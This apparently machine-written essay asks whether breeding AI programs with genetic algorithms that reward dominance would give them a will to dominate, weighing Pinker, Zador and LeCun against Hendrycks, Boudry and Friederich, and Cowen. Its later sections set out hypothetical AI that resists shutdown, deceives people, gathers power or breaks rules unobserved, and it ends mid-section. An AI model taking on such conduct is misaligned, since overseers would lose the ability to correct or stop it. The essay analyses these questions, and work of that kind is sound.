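# Would genetic algorithms that reward dominance produce AI with a will to dominate?

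## What it means to breed programs and reward them for dominance

A genetic algorithm produces computer programs by imitating natural selection. It starts with a population of candidate programs, scores each one, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, developed the method in the 1960s and 1970s, and engineers have since used it to lay out circuits, schedule factory work and set the weights of neural networks. The score can measure anything a computer can calculate, so a designer could put programs into contests and copy the ones that dominate.

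The debate over AI risk raises the question of whether those programs would develop a will to dominate, meaning a lasting motive to control others for its own sake. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a recorded conversation with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the psychologist Steven Pinker traced the human drive to dominate to natural selection and denied that it comes with intelligence. If he is right about the source, breeding programs by pitting them against each other looks like an attempt to recreate that drive.

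Whether rewarding dominance would produce a will to dominate depends heavily on what exactly the score measures and on what the programs contain for selection to work on. Neither of two simple answers therefore works in general. One is that competition would make programs ambitious the same way it made animals ambitious. The other is that the algorithm only handles scores, and a program can win every contest it enters without wanting anything, as a chess engine presumably does.

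### A run by hand

Mitchell (1995) describes the standard procedure in *Genetic Algorithms*. The algorithm starts with a population of random bit strings, each encoding a candidate solution, and a fitness function scores each string. The algorithm then picks two parents at random, favoring higher scores, and may pick the same string more than once. With some probability, it cuts both parents at a random point and swaps their tails (crossover, or recombination). Otherwise it copies them unchanged. It then flips each bit of the offspring with a small probability (mutation). Once there are as many offspring as there were strings in the old population, they replace that population and the process repeats.

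In a toy version, each of four programs meets rivals in six kinds of encounter (at food, at a doorway and so on) and has one bit for each kind. A 1 means the program stands its ground and a 0 means it gives way. The fitness function counts the 1s, which makes it a very crude score for dominance.

| Start | Score | After one round | Score | After two rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 100100 | 2 | E 110010 | 3 | I 111000 | 3 |
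| B 011010 | 3 | F 111011 | 5 | J 111111 | 6 |
| C 000010 | 1 | G 110100 | 3 | K 111011 | 5 |
| D 110011 | 4 | H 100011 | 3 | L 100001 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | | 3.5 | | 4.0 |

The starting scores add up to 10, so if the odds of selection are proportional to score, A has a 20% chance at each draw, B 30%, C 10% and D 40%. Suppose the draw pairs D with B and then D with A, so C leaves no offspring. D and B swap tails after the third bit, yielding 110010 and 011011, and a mutation changes the first bit of the second string to 1, producing F. D and A swap after the second bit and yield G and H. In the next round, F mates with G and then with H. F and G swap after the fourth bit, and a lucky mutation in one of the offspring produces J, which never gives way to anyone. F and H do not cross over, so K is a copy of F, and L is a copy of H made worse by a mutation.

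Real runs go more slowly than this toy run. Mitchell gives one flip per thousand bits as an example of a mutation rate, and 50 to 500 or more generations as a typical length. The toy run had three flips in 48 bits. The designer also chooses the selection pressure, which is how strongly a difference in score changes a candidate's chance of being copied. Here D had four times C's score and four times its odds of being copied, but the designer could have made the odds far steeper.

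J is the most dominant program this fitness function can produce, and it consists of six instructions to stand firm. It does not represent its rivals or have any preference about them. For programs this simple, rewarding dominance clearly does not produce a will to dominate.

Strings can also encode more complex behaviour. Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, bred players for a game in which two parties repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Mitchell explains that a player that remembers only the last turn needs four entries, one for each combination of moves. The string CDCD encodes TIT FOR TAT, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. Axelrod's players remembered three turns, which took 70 bits and allowed 2^70 possible strategies. Such a string is still a lookup table, but the same loop can also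 breed the weights of a neural network. It is then much less obvious what is inside the winner, because the breeder sees its score and the score alone doesn't show why it behaves as it does. Holland, in *Genetic Algorithms*, a popular introduction, advertised the method as one that solves problems even the programs' creators do not fully understand.

In all such breeding, a person writes the fitness function and controls the copying. In *Evolving AI* (2026), the neurologist Steven Novella describes a distinction drawn by others between this breeder scenario and an ecosystem scenario, in which programs vary and copy themselves without outside control and nobody sets the criteria for selection.

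### Fitness and reward

A genetic algorithm "rewards" dominance only in a loose sense. In machine learning, reward usually means something else, and the difference affects what training can put into an agent.

Reward is a concept from reinforcement learning, in which a single agent acts, receives a numerical signal, and changes as a result. The standard equation defines a situation's value in terms of the situations that follow it: V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next situation, γ a discount between 0 and 1, and E an average over what might happen. This recursion lets a reward at the end of a game flow back to the moves that led to it. Evolution assigns credit by survival instead. *AGAR* (2026), a paper on using language models to evolve programs, points out that evolution has no equivalent recursion, because a child program is a new object rather than a later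 state of its parent, and no equation ties the parent's fitness to the child's.

Selecting programs by fitness is less precise than reinforcement learning. Selection copies the whole winning program, including quirks that had nothing to do with the win. Reinforcement learning estimates which actions earned the reward, though often badly.

Evolution and learning can also be nested. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes evolution as a slow process that changes an agent's internal reward function over generations, and learning as a fast one that works within a lifetime. A 1991 algorithm by David Ackley and Michael Littman already had this structure. Evolution set the starting weights of two networks in each agent, one that chose actions and one that evaluated how well things were going. Such an agent has something like a motive, which a lookup table lacks, so selection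 can act on what the agent finds rewarding as well as on what it does.

The source of the internal reward therefore depends on the set-up. In ordinary AI research an engineer writes it, and in animals it ultimately traces back to evolution, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes. A reward that evolves need not resemble the fitness function. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* counts a reward function as aligned with evolution if maximising the reward also maximises fitness, and many different rewards could pass that test in a given environment. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021), which evolved reward signals for the video game Pong with an opponent present, recounts an earlier finding by Satinder Singh and colleagues that the reward found by a search can differ from the one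 the fitness function was meant to produce and still be advantageous. Programs selected for dominance might therefore acquire an inner reward for dominating, but they might equally acquire one for food, speed, or anything else that went along with winning in the environment where they evolved.

A designer can also skip the slow process and write the fitness measure directly into the reward. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) did this with survival and reproduction. One of its reward functions rewards an agent at every time step for living agents that share its genetic material, in proportion to how closely their genetic strings match. A designer could reward dominance in the same way. We can't tell from the reward formula alone whether an agent trained on it would come to want what the reward measures.

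### Three numbers that could all go by the name of dominance

To reward dominance, the designer has to turn it into a number. Suppose three programs share a room with 100 units of food. The first gathers 60 units and runs from every fight. The second gathers 25 and wins every fight it gets into. The third gathers 15 and locks the only door, so the others can't reach the rest of the map. Which program counts as dominant depends on whether the designer scores food, fights won, or control over where the others can go.

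A score for beating opponents picks Bob. This is the natural choice in games because wins are easy to record, but it can miss the strategy that earns the most points. In Axelrod's two tournaments for human-written strategies, with 14 and then 63 entrants, players earned 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator got 5, and the cooperator got nothing. TIT FOR TAT had the highest average score both times, but it would have finished with zero if Axelrod had counted matches won. It defects only after its opponent has defected, so it can never outscore that opponent.

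Scoring by resources held at the end favors Ann. A high score doesn't require contact with a rival, and where resources are plentiful, the best way to earn one may be to gather quickly and leave the others alone.

Cat is selected only if programs are scored on how much they control what other agents can do. The designer might count the squares that a rival can reach in ten moves, and score each program by how much it reduces that number. Biologists have used similar measures with animals. In *Context Specificity of the ANS Stress Response during Two Regrouping Experiments*, a study of goats, the observers counted a goat as dominant if it forced another goat to leave its place, and considered the relationship settled only after the same goat had won at least three such encounters.

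A designer who selects programs on one of these measures may not get the others. Animal behaviour researchers had the same problem when they tried to use one sign of dominance as a stand-in for the rest.

### What biologists mean by dominance

The scientific study of dominance began with chickens. Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, who had recorded who pecked whom in a chicken yard since he was ten, published his account of the "pecking order" in 1922. Primatologists later took up the idea and used mating success and access to food as proxies for dominance, according to *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022). Aggression, copulation and feeding often correlated only weakly with one another, and decades of argument about the concept followed.

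The biologist Carlos Drews defined dominance as a pattern in repeated contests between two animals, in which the same one keeps winning and the other yields by default instead of escalating. Dominance in this sense describes a relationship, and Strauss and colleagues say explicitly that it is not a feature of individuals, though rank can usefully summarise where an individual stands in its group. Psychologists have tended to use the word for a personality trait, as *Assertive, trainable and older dogs are perceived as more dominant* observes. It is easy to switch from one sense to the other when asking whether an AI would have a will to dominate.

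The primatologist Irwin Bernstein argued in *Dominance* (1981) that selection can favour attributes that help an animal establish dominance, but that genes cannot transmit dominance in the relational sense, because it depends on which other animals are present. The same is true of programs. If the top-ranked program is copied until it fills the whole population, half of the contestants will still lose in any contest that must have a loser. The algorithm passes on whatever in the program helped it win, though the win was also partly luck. Strauss and colleagues list chance and social context among the things that decide rank, along with winner effects, in which one victory makes the next more likely.

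Dominance also differs from aggression. The yielding in Drews's definition spares both parties a fight. Vizer, Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Plasticity associated with adoption of social roles in clown anemonefish*, housed young clownfish in pairs matched for size and age and followed 27 pairs for five weeks. One fish in each pair outgrew the other, growing roughly twice as much on average, and both aggression and submission fell as the difference emerged. In a macaque experiment in *The Roles of Dopamine D2 Receptor in the Social Hierarchy*, researchers gave the top-ranked animal a drug that lowered its dominance. They then saw aggression in 28 of 120 observations, compared with 9 of 360 under control conditions. They saw none after giving the same drug to the third- and fifth-ranked animals. The experiment used only one group of monkeys, but the increase was large.

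Dominant animals are not always peaceful, though. Silk, Cant and colleagues (2019), in *Elevated aggression is associated with uncertainty*, ranked 27 dogs from a free-living pack in Rome by who submitted to whom. Aggressive encounters were more common towards the top of the hierarchy, and also around the middle and between dogs of similar rank, where relationships were least stable. *Aggressiveness predicts dominance rank in greylag geese* found that more aggressive geese rank higher. So aggression can help animals win rank, and it probably matters most while ranks are unsettled. A genetic algorithm that reshuffles its population every generation may keep ranks permanently unsettled, in which case the population would never become as calm as a settled hierarchy.

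### Behaviour, means and motive

If the breeding yields a program that reliably drives its rivals off a patch of food, that program could be any of three quite different kinds.

A program bred for dominance may simply behave dominantly in the arena where it evolved. It may seek power as a means, pursuing control because control helps it get food or whatever else it is after. Or it may have a will to dominate. In the training arena, all three kinds of program would drive rivals away and earn the same fitness, so a breeder cannot tell from the scores which kind has evolved.

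Moving the program to a new arena, where food lies behind a gate and a switch shuts the other agents out, could help show whether it has a will to dominate. If it has only learned to shove, it will keep shoving or do nothing useful, and leave the switch alone. If it seeks control as a means of getting food, it will learn to use the switch while food is scarce and stop using it once there is more than it can use. It would show signs of a will to dominate if it kept shutting the others out when food was unlimited, even at a loss to itself, and looked for another method when the switch stopped working.

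The last two conditions are needed because persistence alone is weak evidence. A habit can outlast its use, and an agent that expects the food to run out some day has an ordinary reason to keep the switch. For persistence to count as evidence of the motive, the test would have to give the agent good grounds to believe that the food will last.

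## The view that only selection creates a drive to dominate

Steven Pinker thinks people who expect intelligent machines to seize power have mistaken a fact about humans for a fact about intelligence. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he began from the idea that reasoning is a form of calculation, which machines can carry out as well as brains. He complained that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", in a passage that Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) reproduced. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made much the same case in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019).

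Their shared argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to use knowledge to reach goals.
2. Having that ability does not settle which goals to pursue.
3. Humans seek dominance because their ancestors competed for mates and scarce resources.
4. People design machines, so machines have no such ancestry and pursue whatever goals their designers give them.

If all four are true, a machine will not start wanting to dominate people just because it has become clever enough to do it.

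The separation of goals from intelligence is the least controversial part of this view, and Pinker credits it to David Hume. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker restates it in terms of computation, which he associates with Alan Turing, and control, which he associates with Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. A purpose in Wiener's sense is a mechanism that compares the current state of things with a target and acts to close the gap, as a thermostat set to 20 degrees does. A better processor might help the thermostat reach 20 degrees on less fuel, but it wouldn't change the target to 25. In an essay that Aaronson (2022) published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Pinker makes the same point about basketball, where whether a play is clever or stupid depends on whether the team is trying to win or lose.

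The view depends more on the contrast between ancestry and design. In his conversation with Stuart Russell, recorded by the Future of Life Institute, Pinker described natural selection as a competition for relative success. An animal with three offspring does well if its rivals have two and badly if they have five, so it can gain from a rival's failure as well as from its own efforts. An engineer who builds a dishwasher doesn't normally make it compete in this way.

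Sometimes Pinker concludes only that an intelligent machine need not want power. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article he adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he writes that a machine "designed rather than evolved" could just as easily resemble the shmoos, cartoon creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat. At other times he concludes that the machine won't want power. In *Steven Pinker*, a 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that an AI "won't maximize dominance" if nobody designs it to.

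The weaker conclusion follows from the four steps. The stronger one also requires designers to know what goals they have put into the machine, and Pinker himself has given a reason to doubt this. In *There’s Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History* (Quillette, 2023), he called deep-learning systems opaque because their way of reaching a goal is spread across billions of connection weights that no human can interpret. He expected hybrid systems with explicit goals that people could inspect. The leading systems of 2026 are still trained networks, so the claim that designers choose the goals is weakest for the machines people use.

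Russell and Pinker seem to agree that intelligence by itself doesn't bring a will to dominate. Russell told Pinker that he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who located the danger in such a will, and he called that worry a straw man. He was concerned instead about machines that competently pursue badly specified goals.

### Bees, phones, orangutans and elephants

Pinker used the examples of the bee and the phone to argue against a slightly different claim, that any intelligent system must try to preserve itself because it can't achieve anything once it is gone.

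When a bee stings a person, its barbed stinger comes loose and the bee dies. Pinker says the bee is programmed to serve the survival of the colony. This works as a counterexample because the bee pursues a goal even though doing so kills it. But natural selection made the bee, so it is weak evidence about machines that weren't produced by selection. It does show that selection can produce self-sacrifice when that helps to get genes copied. Worker bees rarely breed, but the colony they defend contains the queen, who does.

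A bee will die attacking an intruder. Someone who bred programs by scoring them on how well their team did might similarly get programs that are very aggressive towards outsiders and have no concern for their own survival. So a machine's lack of a survival instinct is, by itself, little reassurance about how it will treat rivals.

Pinker points out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet or letting the battery run down. This refutes the idea that complexity alone creates self-preservation, but it is a poor test of the claim about intelligent systems, because a phone doesn't choose actions by predicting their results. Pinker adds that engineers could program a phone to whine like a child and refuse orders when its power ran low, but that nobody would buy it. People do buy phones that repeatedly warn them about the battery, and robot vacuum cleaners that drive themselves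 back to the charger. Manufacturers add a little self-maintenance when customers find it useful. This is very far from dominance, but the market probably won't eliminate self-protective behaviour as reliably as Pinker's joke suggests.

Zador and LeCun's animal examples are better evidence. Zador and LeCun suggest that if humans had descended from creatures like orangutans or elephants, people might be less inclined to link intelligence with dominance. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. The males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females don't seek dominance, though the males occasionally fight over them.

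Comparing the sexes is useful because it holds the species constant. A bull elephant is presumably about as intelligent as a cow, so intelligence can't easily explain why he fights for rank and she doesn't. The two differ in how much they gain by winning. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence, though they give no figures for either correlation. Testosterone is part of how a male body produces the behaviour that selection favoured, so it doesn't compete with selection as an explanation.

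The same comparison counts against the simplest version of their thesis. The subtitle of the Scientific American article traces the impulse to dominate to a survival instinct, and the survival instinct to evolution. But female elephants evolved too, and they presumably want to live as much as the males do. If the article describes them correctly, neither natural selection nor a survival instinct is enough to produce a dominance hierarchy. Selection has to take place where dominating others is an advantage. Even then the motive is uncertain, because a male orangutan that fights over a female may want only the female.

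### Whether anything else could create the drive

Every creature known to have a drive to dominate is a product of natural selection, but this is weak evidence that only selection can create the drive. Until recently, every creature with a mind was a product of natural selection, including those with no interest in dominance, so there were no other minds to compare them with. Someone reasoning the same way in 1700 could have concluded that only evolution produces flying machines, since birds, bats and insects had all evolved.

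In the Popular Science article, Pinker jokes that fearing AI takeover is like fearing that jet planes, having outflown eagles, will someday swoop down and seize our cattle. His point is that people who fear takeover are confusing ability with appetite. Evolution gave eagles both the ability to fly and an appetite for prey, while engineers gave jets only the ability. But engineers can also build in something that works like an appetite, as they do in guided missiles.

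Pinker claims that intelligence alone won't produce a drive to dominate, but he does not seem to believe that only selection can. He told Russell that evolution or culture might program goals into people, and on the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that natural selection had done something like engineering on the human brain. If selection is comparable to engineering, then engineering might produce what selection produced. Zador and LeCun come closer to the "only selection" view, since they say AI has no survival instinct because it did not undergo natural selection. But even they say that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

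Training may also create a drive to dominate. In Executive Functions' *The God Test*, an interview about a book of that name, the author says that training a large language model is a lot like natural selection, and that the machine reverse-engineers some cognitive functions in the process. The resemblance is loose, because ordinary training adjusts one network and does not copy the winners from a population. But it produces systems that nobody designed part by part, so Pinker's choice between "designed" and "evolved" leaves out most of modern AI. A language model also learns from text by humans, who evolved to care about status. It could pick up some of their behaviour without competing, but it is much less clear whether it would pick up the motive.

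A machine might also seek control without having a will to dominate, because control would help it achieve some other goal. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) identifies this as the argument most commentators use, and cites Russell's quip that a robot can't fetch coffee if it's dead.

The harm could be just as great. In Russell's "gorilla problem", gorillas are stronger than humans but live at our mercy. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on AI and evolution, replies that natural selection made both species, so we can learn little from the comparison about an AI that natural selection did not make. This is a fair point about motives, but people who clear a forest for farmland destroy the gorillas' home without any wish to dominate them.

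The physicist David Deutsch suggests a more unusual route in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He argues that a truly creative machine can't be obedient, because nobody knows in advance what knowledge a problem will require. In 1900 nobody would have guessed that the uranium atom would help to generate electricity, and a machine unable to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. He extends the argument to values, saying that a creative system has to choose which lines of inquiry to follow and so must be able to change the values it started with. He thinks that keeping such a system in servitude could lead to a slave revolt.

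Pinker replied that a machine might need unlimited knowledge without needing unlimited goals. It could invent a melody or a cure without wanting to walk around, unless someone programmed that drive into it. Pinker has the stronger argument about dominance. A machine that can revise its values need not come to want power, and a slave who revolts may only want to be free of a master. Deutsch's objection is stronger against the assumption that a machine's goals will stay as its designers set them.

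### If people bred machines to dominate

The argument leaves an obvious question open. If competition gave humans a drive to dominate, could selection for dominance give one to machines?

Even if only selection could produce the drive, it wouldn't follow that selection always does. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, so it rewarded dominance only when dominance led to more of them. In the essay that Aaronson published, Pinker lists power and status among the goals that selection built into humans, alongside comfort, pleasure, reputation, curiosity and the well-being of loved ones. These goals can trade off against each other. A genetic algorithm that scored only dominance would not directly select for the others, so it might breed something more single-minded than any human. If the programs were simple enough, it might also breed winners with no motives at all.

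Pinker comes close to accepting that people could build a machine with a drive to dominate. He told Fridman that AI had no reason to evolve towards domination "as long as someone isn't building a megalomaniacal artificial intelligence", which suggests that someone could build one. In the Popular Science article he grants that one can imagine a malevolent, tamper-proof Doomsday Computer, and advises, "Don't build one." He doesn't say in either place what would happen if someone bred AI systems in contests, and he doesn't seem to have discussed genetic algorithms in connection with dominance. The claim that AI would seek dominance only if a genetic algorithm rewarded it therefore extends his argument and shouldn't be attributed to him.

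Pinker's advice is sensible, but it works only if everyone follows it. When Fridman remarked that engineers choose not to build destructive power into their systems, Pinker replied that weapons are an exception, since their purpose is to destroy people. Weapons developers would also have the most obvious reason to breed programs that beat opponents. In *Why Smart People Believe Stupid Things* (The Free Press, 2024), Pinker still thought that "doomers" had made no good case that AI will inevitably try to take over. Someone could agree with him and still worry about a machine bred to fight.

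Zador and LeCun reassure readers only about accidental takeovers. They predict that people will almost certainly weaponise AI, and they imagine armies of superintelligent robots fighting a third world war, but they insist that those robots would stay under human command. Much of their confidence comes from AI never having gone through natural selection, so it wouldn't automatically extend to robots that an army had bred by making them fight each other, a case they don't discuss.

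How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* says that humans will probably need an evolutionary algorithm to build a machine that thinks better than they do. It also describes an evolutionary experiment that surprised its creators, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, by producing a radio. If the forecast had come true, Pinker's exemption for designed machines would not have covered the most capable AI systems. So far, progress at the frontier has come mainly from training large networks, and evolutionary methods have played a minor role. The article is about evolving intelligence and doesn't propose rewarding dominance.

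The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that at least one kind of selection would give AI a will to dominate. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, he says we should not expect selfish instincts in AI "unless we allow them to evolve through blind natural selection". *The Selfish Machine*, his paper with Simon Friederich, treats natural selection as a process that can run in any material. It requires individuals that vary, differences in how well they reproduce, and offspring that inherit the traits behind those differences. A genetic algorithm meets these requirements through mutation, scoring and copying, so its candidates being software does not rule out natural selection.

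Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, thinks that competition between AI developers is already subjecting AI to natural selection. Boudry disagrees. He thinks that today's AI develops much more like domestic animals, because people decide which systems get to reproduce. Using a genetic algorithm to breed AI for dominance doesn't fit neatly into either description. The selection isn't blind, since a person chose the score, but that person is selecting for dominance, while a domesticator would select for friendliness and obedience. Read strictly, Boudry's exception covers only AI that evolves without a breeder. His reason for making it probably applies to AI bred for dominance as well, because he worries about the traits that blind selection favours, and a breeder can favour the same traits on purpose.

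## Whether competition between AI systems breeds selfishness, or breeders keep them docile

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies and between countries already selects for AI that behaves selfishly, even if nobody breeds it for dominance. Organisations keep and copy the systems that help them beat their rivals, and after enough rounds he expects the most influential systems to deceive people, gather power and resist shutdown. If he is right, a genetic algorithm that rewarded dominance would only speed up this process.

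Hendrycks calls an organism or a program "selfish" if its behaviour spreads its own information, meaning its genes or its code, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, and Hendrycks cites an estimate that this accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. A gene for kindness to all cubs would become less common whatever the lions felt. By the same standard, an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless often behaves selfishly, even if it has no idea what a person is.

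Selfishness in this sense is very different from a will to dominate. In an appendix, Hendrycks points out that hoarding power can lower an agent's fitness, since an agent may spread its information better by giving up some of its resources to create offspring. He mentions that elephants evolve to be smaller and less powerful where they have no predators. By his argument, we should expect dominance only where it leads to more copies, which a breeder ensures by scoring programs on dominance.

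### Three conditions and an equation

To show that natural selection applies to AI, Hendrycks uses the same three conditions as Boudry and Friederich: variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. He thinks that even web browsers meet these conditions, which the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated. Internet Explorer lost its users as it fell behind, and Microsoft moved to a browser built on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

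AI agents vary because militaries, companies and individuals adapt them to different purposes. They resemble their predecessors because developers modify existing systems and, even when training a network from scratch, usually reuse an architecture, a dataset or a training environment. They spread at different rates because customers adopt some and drop others. Hendrycks adds that a human generation takes decades, while AI generations could eventually take minutes.

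He also appeals to the Price equation, which tracks how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Its standard form is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average number of copies, and Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its copies. The first term measures the extent to which individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures any change in the trait during copying.

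Suppose half the AI agents in a population resist shutdown (z = 1) and half comply (z = 0). Suppose also that all copies are exact, so the second term is zero. If resisters leave three copies each and compliers leave one, the average number of copies is two and the covariance is 0.5. The share of resisters then rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from 50% to 75%. If customers instead send resisters back to the manufacturer, so that resisters leave one copy each and compliers leave three, the covariance is −0.5 and the share of resisters falls from 50% to 25%.

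Both populations meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. These conditions establish that selection will happen but not which traits it will favor, so Hendrycks needs a separate reason to think that systems with selfish traits will be copied more.

Hendrycks's best reason is that constraints can put an AI at a disadvantage. One company might tell its AI to plan a marketing campaign without breaking the law, while a less scrupulous competitor tells its own AI not to get caught. The competitor's AI can do everything the law-abiding one can, and can also break the law when nobody is looking, so it should do at least as well and sometimes better. Hendrycks also expects systems built into a firm's daily operations to outlast systems that a manager can easily switch off.

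The extra options gained by breaking the rules are an advantage only until the fines exceed the profits or customers leave. Hendrycks also points out that people could inspect the explicit rules of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, but its successors taught themselves, and large language models acquired abilities that their developers hadn't anticipated. This history is fair evidence that competition leads developers to trade transparency for performance, but much weaker evidence that it makes the systems selfish. Selfish traits would, however, be harder to notice in a system that nobody can inspect.

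### Why cooperation might leave people out

Natural selection produces cooperation as well as selfishness. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and sterile ants spend their lives working for a queen. Hendrycks accepts this, but he thinks the mechanisms behind cooperation would mostly lead AIs to cooperate with each other.

Reciprocity works when both sides have something to offer. He expects AIs to deal fairly with people while they still need human help, but to lose interest once they are far more capable, just as people often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens. A good reputation among humans would be of little use to them for the same reason.

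Under kin selection, a tendency to help relatives spreads through shared genes if rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. Hendrycks states the rule the wrong way round, but his argument relies on the usual version. People and programs share almost no heritable information, so r is close to zero and even a huge benefit to a person wouldn't outweigh a small cost to the program. Hendrycks remarks that people are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't like AIs to treat us the way we treat cows. Group selection might do more harm than good, because it favours kindness within the group and ruthlessness towards outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, are often generous to their own troop and vicious to others.

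He also considers the hope that more intelligent AIs will discover morality. For this to protect people, reason must be able to discover moral truths, those truths must be good for humans, and the AIs must act on them. He thinks each is possible but that betting on all three would be folly. A utilitarian AI, for example, might decide that humans use too much space and energy, and that replacing them with AIs would produce more pleasure.

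These arguments seem fairly strong for AIs that already make their own copies and no longer depend on anyone, but they are weaker for the period before that. As long as people decide which systems to copy, they control what matters most to a system's fitness, and a system that serves them well gets copied more. Hendrycks has to explain how that arrangement breaks down.

### Tyler Cowen asks for a model

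The economist Tyler Cowen thought such an extreme conclusion needed more than verbal argument. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% and asked why Hendrycks hadn't built a formal model, since such models are common in evolutionary biology and economics. Cowen wanted the model to include two assumptions.

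One of Cowen's points was that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Users had already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Cowen wondered whether some people would opt for ruthless AIs, but said that he doesn't look for ruthless employees. In terms of the Price equation, he was suggesting that the covariance between ruthlessness and copying could well be negative. Hendrycks's paper contains a partial answer, which is that customers also adopt products that merely appear useful. The difference between being useful and appearing useful matters more as an AI's work becomes harder to check.

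Cowen also assumed that people can give AIs principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's pay to results so that the employer doesn't have to watch the work. If the agent doesn't mind risk, such a contract can in theory get the best possible result, for instance by letting the agent keep everything it earns above a fixed fee. If the agent dislikes risk, it will do less than it should, and if it stops working altogether, people may stop investing in it. The contract works only if the employer controls something that the agent wants and can't simply take. Cowen limited the claim to "some while" into the evolutionary process, and a useful model would have to predict when that period ends.

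His request was reasonable. The verbal argument shows how selfish AI could spread, but whether the probability exceeds 80% also depends on how strongly customers punish bad behaviour, how often they detect it and how fast systems change. A model would need values for all three. It would also need to include buyers with different tastes, such as a breeder who rewards dominance and so does want ruthless AI.

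### How Darwinian AI development is

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions of natural selection partway through his argument. To show that AI undergoes natural selection, he uses Lewontin's minimal conditions, which dog breeding meets as well as evolution in the wild does. But he bases his prediction that AI will be selfish on evolution in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed.

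Hendrycks explains in his appendix that he ignores this difference because developers who want to stay in business have to select whatever AI keeps them competitive, not the AI they would ideally like. He therefore thinks nearly all industrial AI development is easy to interpret as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that selection takes place with or without a breeder, but which traits it favours depends on whether there is one. Their logic seems right, but Hendrycks's argument depends on how much freedom the breeders have, which is a factual question that no definition can settle.

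Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" according to how closely they resemble the standard cases of natural selection. One dimension is how accurately individuals replicate. Without proofreading, DNA copying makes about one error per 100,000 nucleotides. With repair, the rate in complex cells is generally at most one in ten billion. Computers also copy accurately, and Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks doesn't say whether AI's mutations would come from copying errors or from designers.

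Another dimension is how smooth the fitness landscape is. In a smooth landscape, a small change in design makes a small change in success, so a population can improve gradually. In a rugged one, engineers can skip over the poor designs that lie between better ones, because they partly understand their systems and can redesign them wholesale. Godfrey-Smith also asks whether a population has specialised reproductive cells, as animals do and slime molds do not, and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on chance.

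Boudry and Friederich also consider the shape of the family tree. Animals inherit from their parents, but AI companies borrow from competitors and open-source projects, so branches merge, which somewhat weakens natural selection. They consider the most important dimension to be how far intelligent agents direct the process, above all by choosing what to select. The table below compares four of these features and adds the kind of genetic algorithm someone might use to breed for dominance.

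| | Animals in the wild | Commercial AI development | Genetic algorithm scoring dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Largely deliberate changes by engineers | Random mutation and recombination |
| Size of changes | Usually small | Often large redesigns | Usually small |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From any system worth borrowing from | From one or two parents |
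| Who sets the criterion | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators | One breeder |

The genetic algorithm resembles nature in every row except the last, so much of what Boudry and Friederich say about how AI is engineered doesn't apply to it. Their reassurance therefore depends entirely on what the breeder wants.

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that selection in ordinary AI training acts on parameters and procedures, not on whole systems that face survival. This applies less to a genetic algorithm, which discards whole programs. But the algorithm does all the copying itself after the contest, so a program that didn't resist deletion at that stage would be copied just as often, whereas a lion that didn't protect itself would probably leave fewer cubs. Breeding for dominance might therefore produce programs that crush their rivals but have no survival instinct, unless staying alive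 during the contest adds to the score.

### Dogs, airlines and robots in a park

Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. Dogs have often faced severe selection against aggression, because owners kill a dog that attacks people or stop it from breeding. Competition to reproduce can therefore be fierce and still favour the meekest dogs. Boudry and Friederich think AI is in much the same position, since developers will try to weed out systems that seem deceitful or hungry for power.

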